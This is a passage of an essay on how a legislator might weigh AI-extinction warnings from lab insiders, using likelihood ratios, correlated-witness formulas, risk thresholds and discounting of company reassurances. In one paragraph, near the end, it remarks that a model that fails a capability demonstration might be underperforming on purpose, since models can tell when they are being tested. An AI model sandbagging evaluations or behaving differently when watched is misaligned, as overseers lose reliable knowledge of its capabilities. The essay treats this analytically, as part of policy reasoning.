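Both methods also leave out how Hubinger got to 10%, which is the most important question. Suppose he and the listener both started at 1%, and he moved to 10% because of test results she hasn't seen. If she trusts his reading of them, she should move to 10% too, since she would have done the same had she seen the results. If he instead reached 10% years ago from published arguments that she has already read and found weak, his figure gives her much less reason to move. Averaging is a compromise for a listener who can't tell which happened.

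When two people have separate evidence, the right estimate may be higher or lower than both of theirs. In an example from the LessWrong essay, two experts start at 10%, and each finds independent evidence that moves them to 25%. Each piece of evidence triples the odds, so together they multiply the odds by nine, and someone who knows about both should estimate 50%.

### Witnesses who aren't independent

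However, few insiders have wholly separate evidence. In his paper on choosing between experts, Goldman uses Bayes' rule to work out how much a second witness adds. When two people both believe a claim, he finds their combined likelihood ratio by multiplying the first person's ratio by a second one. This second ratio is the probability that the second person agrees with the first if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they agree if it is false.

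If the second person is a blind follower, both of those chances are 100%, so the extra ratio is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. Goldman points out that the follower needn't be blind. Someone who agrees with the first witness 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true also has a ratio of 1. He calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

Suppose Coxon's warning has a ratio of 2 and raises a legislator's estimate that the risk is high from 30% to 46%. Hubinger then backs him. If Hubinger was 80% likely to do so whether the risk is high or low, she should stay at 46%. If he was 80% likely to do so when the risk is high and 60% likely when it is low, his support has a ratio of 1.33 and she moves to 53%. If his warning were fully independent of Coxon's and also had a ratio of 2, she would reach 63%.

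Hubinger's agreement can count even if he has heard Coxon's arguments, provided he would have noticed if the claim were false. Goldman allows that a second expert may listen to the first one's reasons, look for flaws that the first one missed, find none and then agree.

In *When experts disagree* (2006), the philosopher David Coady replied that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't generally true and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement could be informative because the follower chose whom to follow. Marks has worked with many people at Anthropic and presumably knows whose judgement is good. Even if he had simply trusted Coxon, outsiders could learn a little about Coxon from Marks's decision to recommend that thread and not somebody else's. But Goldman's calculation can accommodate this, because Marks would then be more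 likely to recommend the thread if it were right than if it were wrong.

For a large group, statisticians use a simple formula. If *n* people each give an estimate, and *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors, the average of their estimates is as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The correlation ranges from 0, when people's mistakes are unrelated, to 1, when everyone makes the same mistake. The formula assumes that each person is equally reliable. The table applies it to groups of different sizes, up to roughly the number of people who signed July's open letter.

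| Number of people | r = 0.05 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,100 | 19.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, 1,100 signatories count as about 3.3 independent people, hardly more than the first ten did. The total can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, however many people sign. One outsider whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise the total from 3.3 to 4.3, more than another million signatures from the same companies could.

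Nobody knows the true correlation, but it is unlikely to be close to zero, because the signatories work for a few companies, often move between them and read many of the same papers. They didn't give any estimates, so the formula can only illustrate how little a long list of names might add. It doesn't show that the signatories are wrong, since people can agree because they have all noticed the same fact.

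The kind of outsider matters too. *Value of independence between experts*, a 2024 philosophy article, argues that experts who examine a hypothesis from a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept it by mistake. A virologist and a specialist in industrial accidents might find faults in an extinction scenario that another hundred machine-learning researchers would miss, or confirm that a step the researchers had only assumed is realistic.

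### Whether the discount changes a decision

A legislator doesn't need an exact probability if every plausible one leads to the same vote. Suppose four measures would each halve the chance of catastrophe but differ in cost. A measure is worth adopting if it costs less than half the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the loss a catastrophe would cause.

| Measure | Cost, as a share of the loss from a catastrophe | Worth it if the chance is above |
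|---|---|---|
| Inspections and incident reports | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| A year of slower development | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| A ban lasting many years | 2% | 4% |
| A permanent ban | 10% | 20% |

The legislator who started at 1% supported inspections and the slower year before she heard Hubinger, and she would still support both whether she ended at 2.3%, 3.2% or 5.5%. None of those estimates would justify a permanent ban. Only her decision on the long ban depends on the calculation. The long ban is justified if she takes Hubinger's 10% at face value and averages the probabilities, which gives 5.5%. It isn't justified if she halves his odds first, which lowers the average to about 3.1%, or if she averages log-odds instead, with or without the halving. Real measures wouldn't all be equally effective, and people disagree enormously about their costs, so she would need to repeat the calculation with her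 own figures.

She could also borrow a threshold from an industry that already manages the risk of rare disasters. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. American aviation regulators expect a manufacturer to show that any failure likely to destroy an airliner will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per year for accidents that damage a reactor's core, or about 0.1% per reactor over a decade.

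The legislator's 2.3% is 23 times the nuclear benchmark of 0.1%. To bring her combined estimate down to that benchmark, she would have to divide Hubinger's odds by more than 1,100 instead of by two, and no evidence about biased experts supports a discount close to that large. But her own 1% was already ten times the benchmark, so if she accepts the nuclear standard, she has reason to act even if she doesn't believe Hubinger at all.

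Hubinger's testimony matters more to a colleague who starts at 0.01%, well below the benchmark, because whether he crosses it depends on how far he trusts insiders. If he halves Hubinger's odds and gives both views equal weight, he reaches 0.24%, which is above it. He would stay below it if he divided the odds by more than 11 instead, which someone who trusts the superforecasters could defend. He would also stay below it, at 0.02%, if he halved the odds but gave Hubinger only a tenth of the weight.

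The nuclear benchmark is strict even though it covers harms far smaller than human extinction. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island badly damaged a reactor's core but directly killed nobody, so a regulator who applied the same tolerance to extinction would treat two very unequal harms alike. But blocking an AI model may remove less of the risk than blocking a reactor does. When a regulator refuses to license a reactor, the danger from that reactor disappears. If the United States stopped Anthropic from training a model, a rival might train a similar one, so the legislator should ask how much a measure would reduce the total risk before she compares anything with a threshold.

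### The same discount for reassurance

Companies also testify that their models are safe, and a listener who discounts their alarm has to discount those assurances too. Suppose a company would call a new model safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it had a serious flaw. A legislator who put the chance of a flaw at 30% should lower it only to 27% after hearing the assurance. She would learn much more if the company admitted to a flaw, because it would be four times as likely to do so if the model had one as if it didn't.

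The same adjustment works for probabilities. If she halves the odds when an insider who gains from alarm says 10%, she should double them when a company that gains from calm says 0.1%. Combining the doubled odds with her own 1% would give her 0.45%, instead of the 0.32% she would get without the adjustment. Doubling Huang's zero leaves it at zero, so she would first have to replace it with a small positive number.

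The direction of the adjustment depends on the statement, and one company's statements can need adjusting in opposite directions in the same week. Anthropic may gain from alarm about superintelligence while it is raising money, and from calm about the model it is about to sell. A senator who dismisses the company's warnings as marketing, then quotes its safety report as proof that regulation is unnecessary, has discounted only the testimony he didn't like. An activist who quotes Hubinger's 10% figure but ignores his statement that present models pose little risk has done the same.

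Evidence that outsiders can check would be better than any discount, but it is harder to get for a claim of safety than for a claim of danger. In *Signaling Games*, Sobel notes that a pianist can prove she plays at least as well as she claims by playing, but can't prove that she plays no better, because listeners may suspect her of playing badly on purpose. A developer can similarly prove that a model can break into a network by demonstrating it in front of witnesses. If the model fails, the witnesses can't be sure that it was unable to succeed, particularly when models can tell that they are being tested. A company that says its model is too weak to be dangerous is therefore asking for more trust than one that says its model is dangerously strong.

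### The problem of invented inputs

A critic could object that this arithmetic makes guesses look like measurements. The legislator made up her 30% and her likelihood ratio, then reported the resulting 46% as a finding. Someone with a conclusion in mind can choose inputs that lead to it. Hubinger's own figure may also not belong in a formula, since Axios notes that inside a lab a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

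Much of this objection is right. Small changes to the inputs can have large effects, as the table shows.

| Credence before the warning | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 46% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 86% |

From this table, a legislator can defend at most the claim that her credence lies somewhere between 10% and 86%. Announcing 46% would mislead people, and announcing 46.2% would mislead them more. A government report that printed 2.3% as the chance of human extinction would be worse still, because journalists would repeat the figure without mentioning the guesses behind it.

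But she is still making these guesses even if she doesn't write them down. A senator who says that Coxon's resignation "proves nothing" is assuming that frightened researchers would resign just as often if there were no danger, while one who says that it settles the matter is assuming that they almost never would. Neither has to defend the assumption until he puts a number on it. Then a colleague can ask where the 5% came from, and he may realize that he has no answer.

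She can limit the temptation to cheat by writing down before a hearing, next to her own estimate, the ratio she would give to each thing a witness might say. If she decides that alarm from Amodei has a ratio of 1.2, she can't later raise it to 6 just because he is persuasive. She should also work out beforehand how reassurance from him would change her estimate. If alarm would make her more worried and reassurance would too, because she'd take it as a cover-up, she has made a mistake. A warning can be evidence of danger only if its absence is at least slight evidence of safety.

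The calculation can also help two people find the source of their disagreement. The legislator who started at 1% and her colleague who started at 0.01% both halved Hubinger's odds and gave him equal weight, yet they finished at 2.3% and 0.24%. Arguing about his shares and his sincerity wouldn't narrow that gap, because they agree about him. They disagree about how dangerous AI seemed before he said anything, and they can't use his testimony to settle which of them was right.
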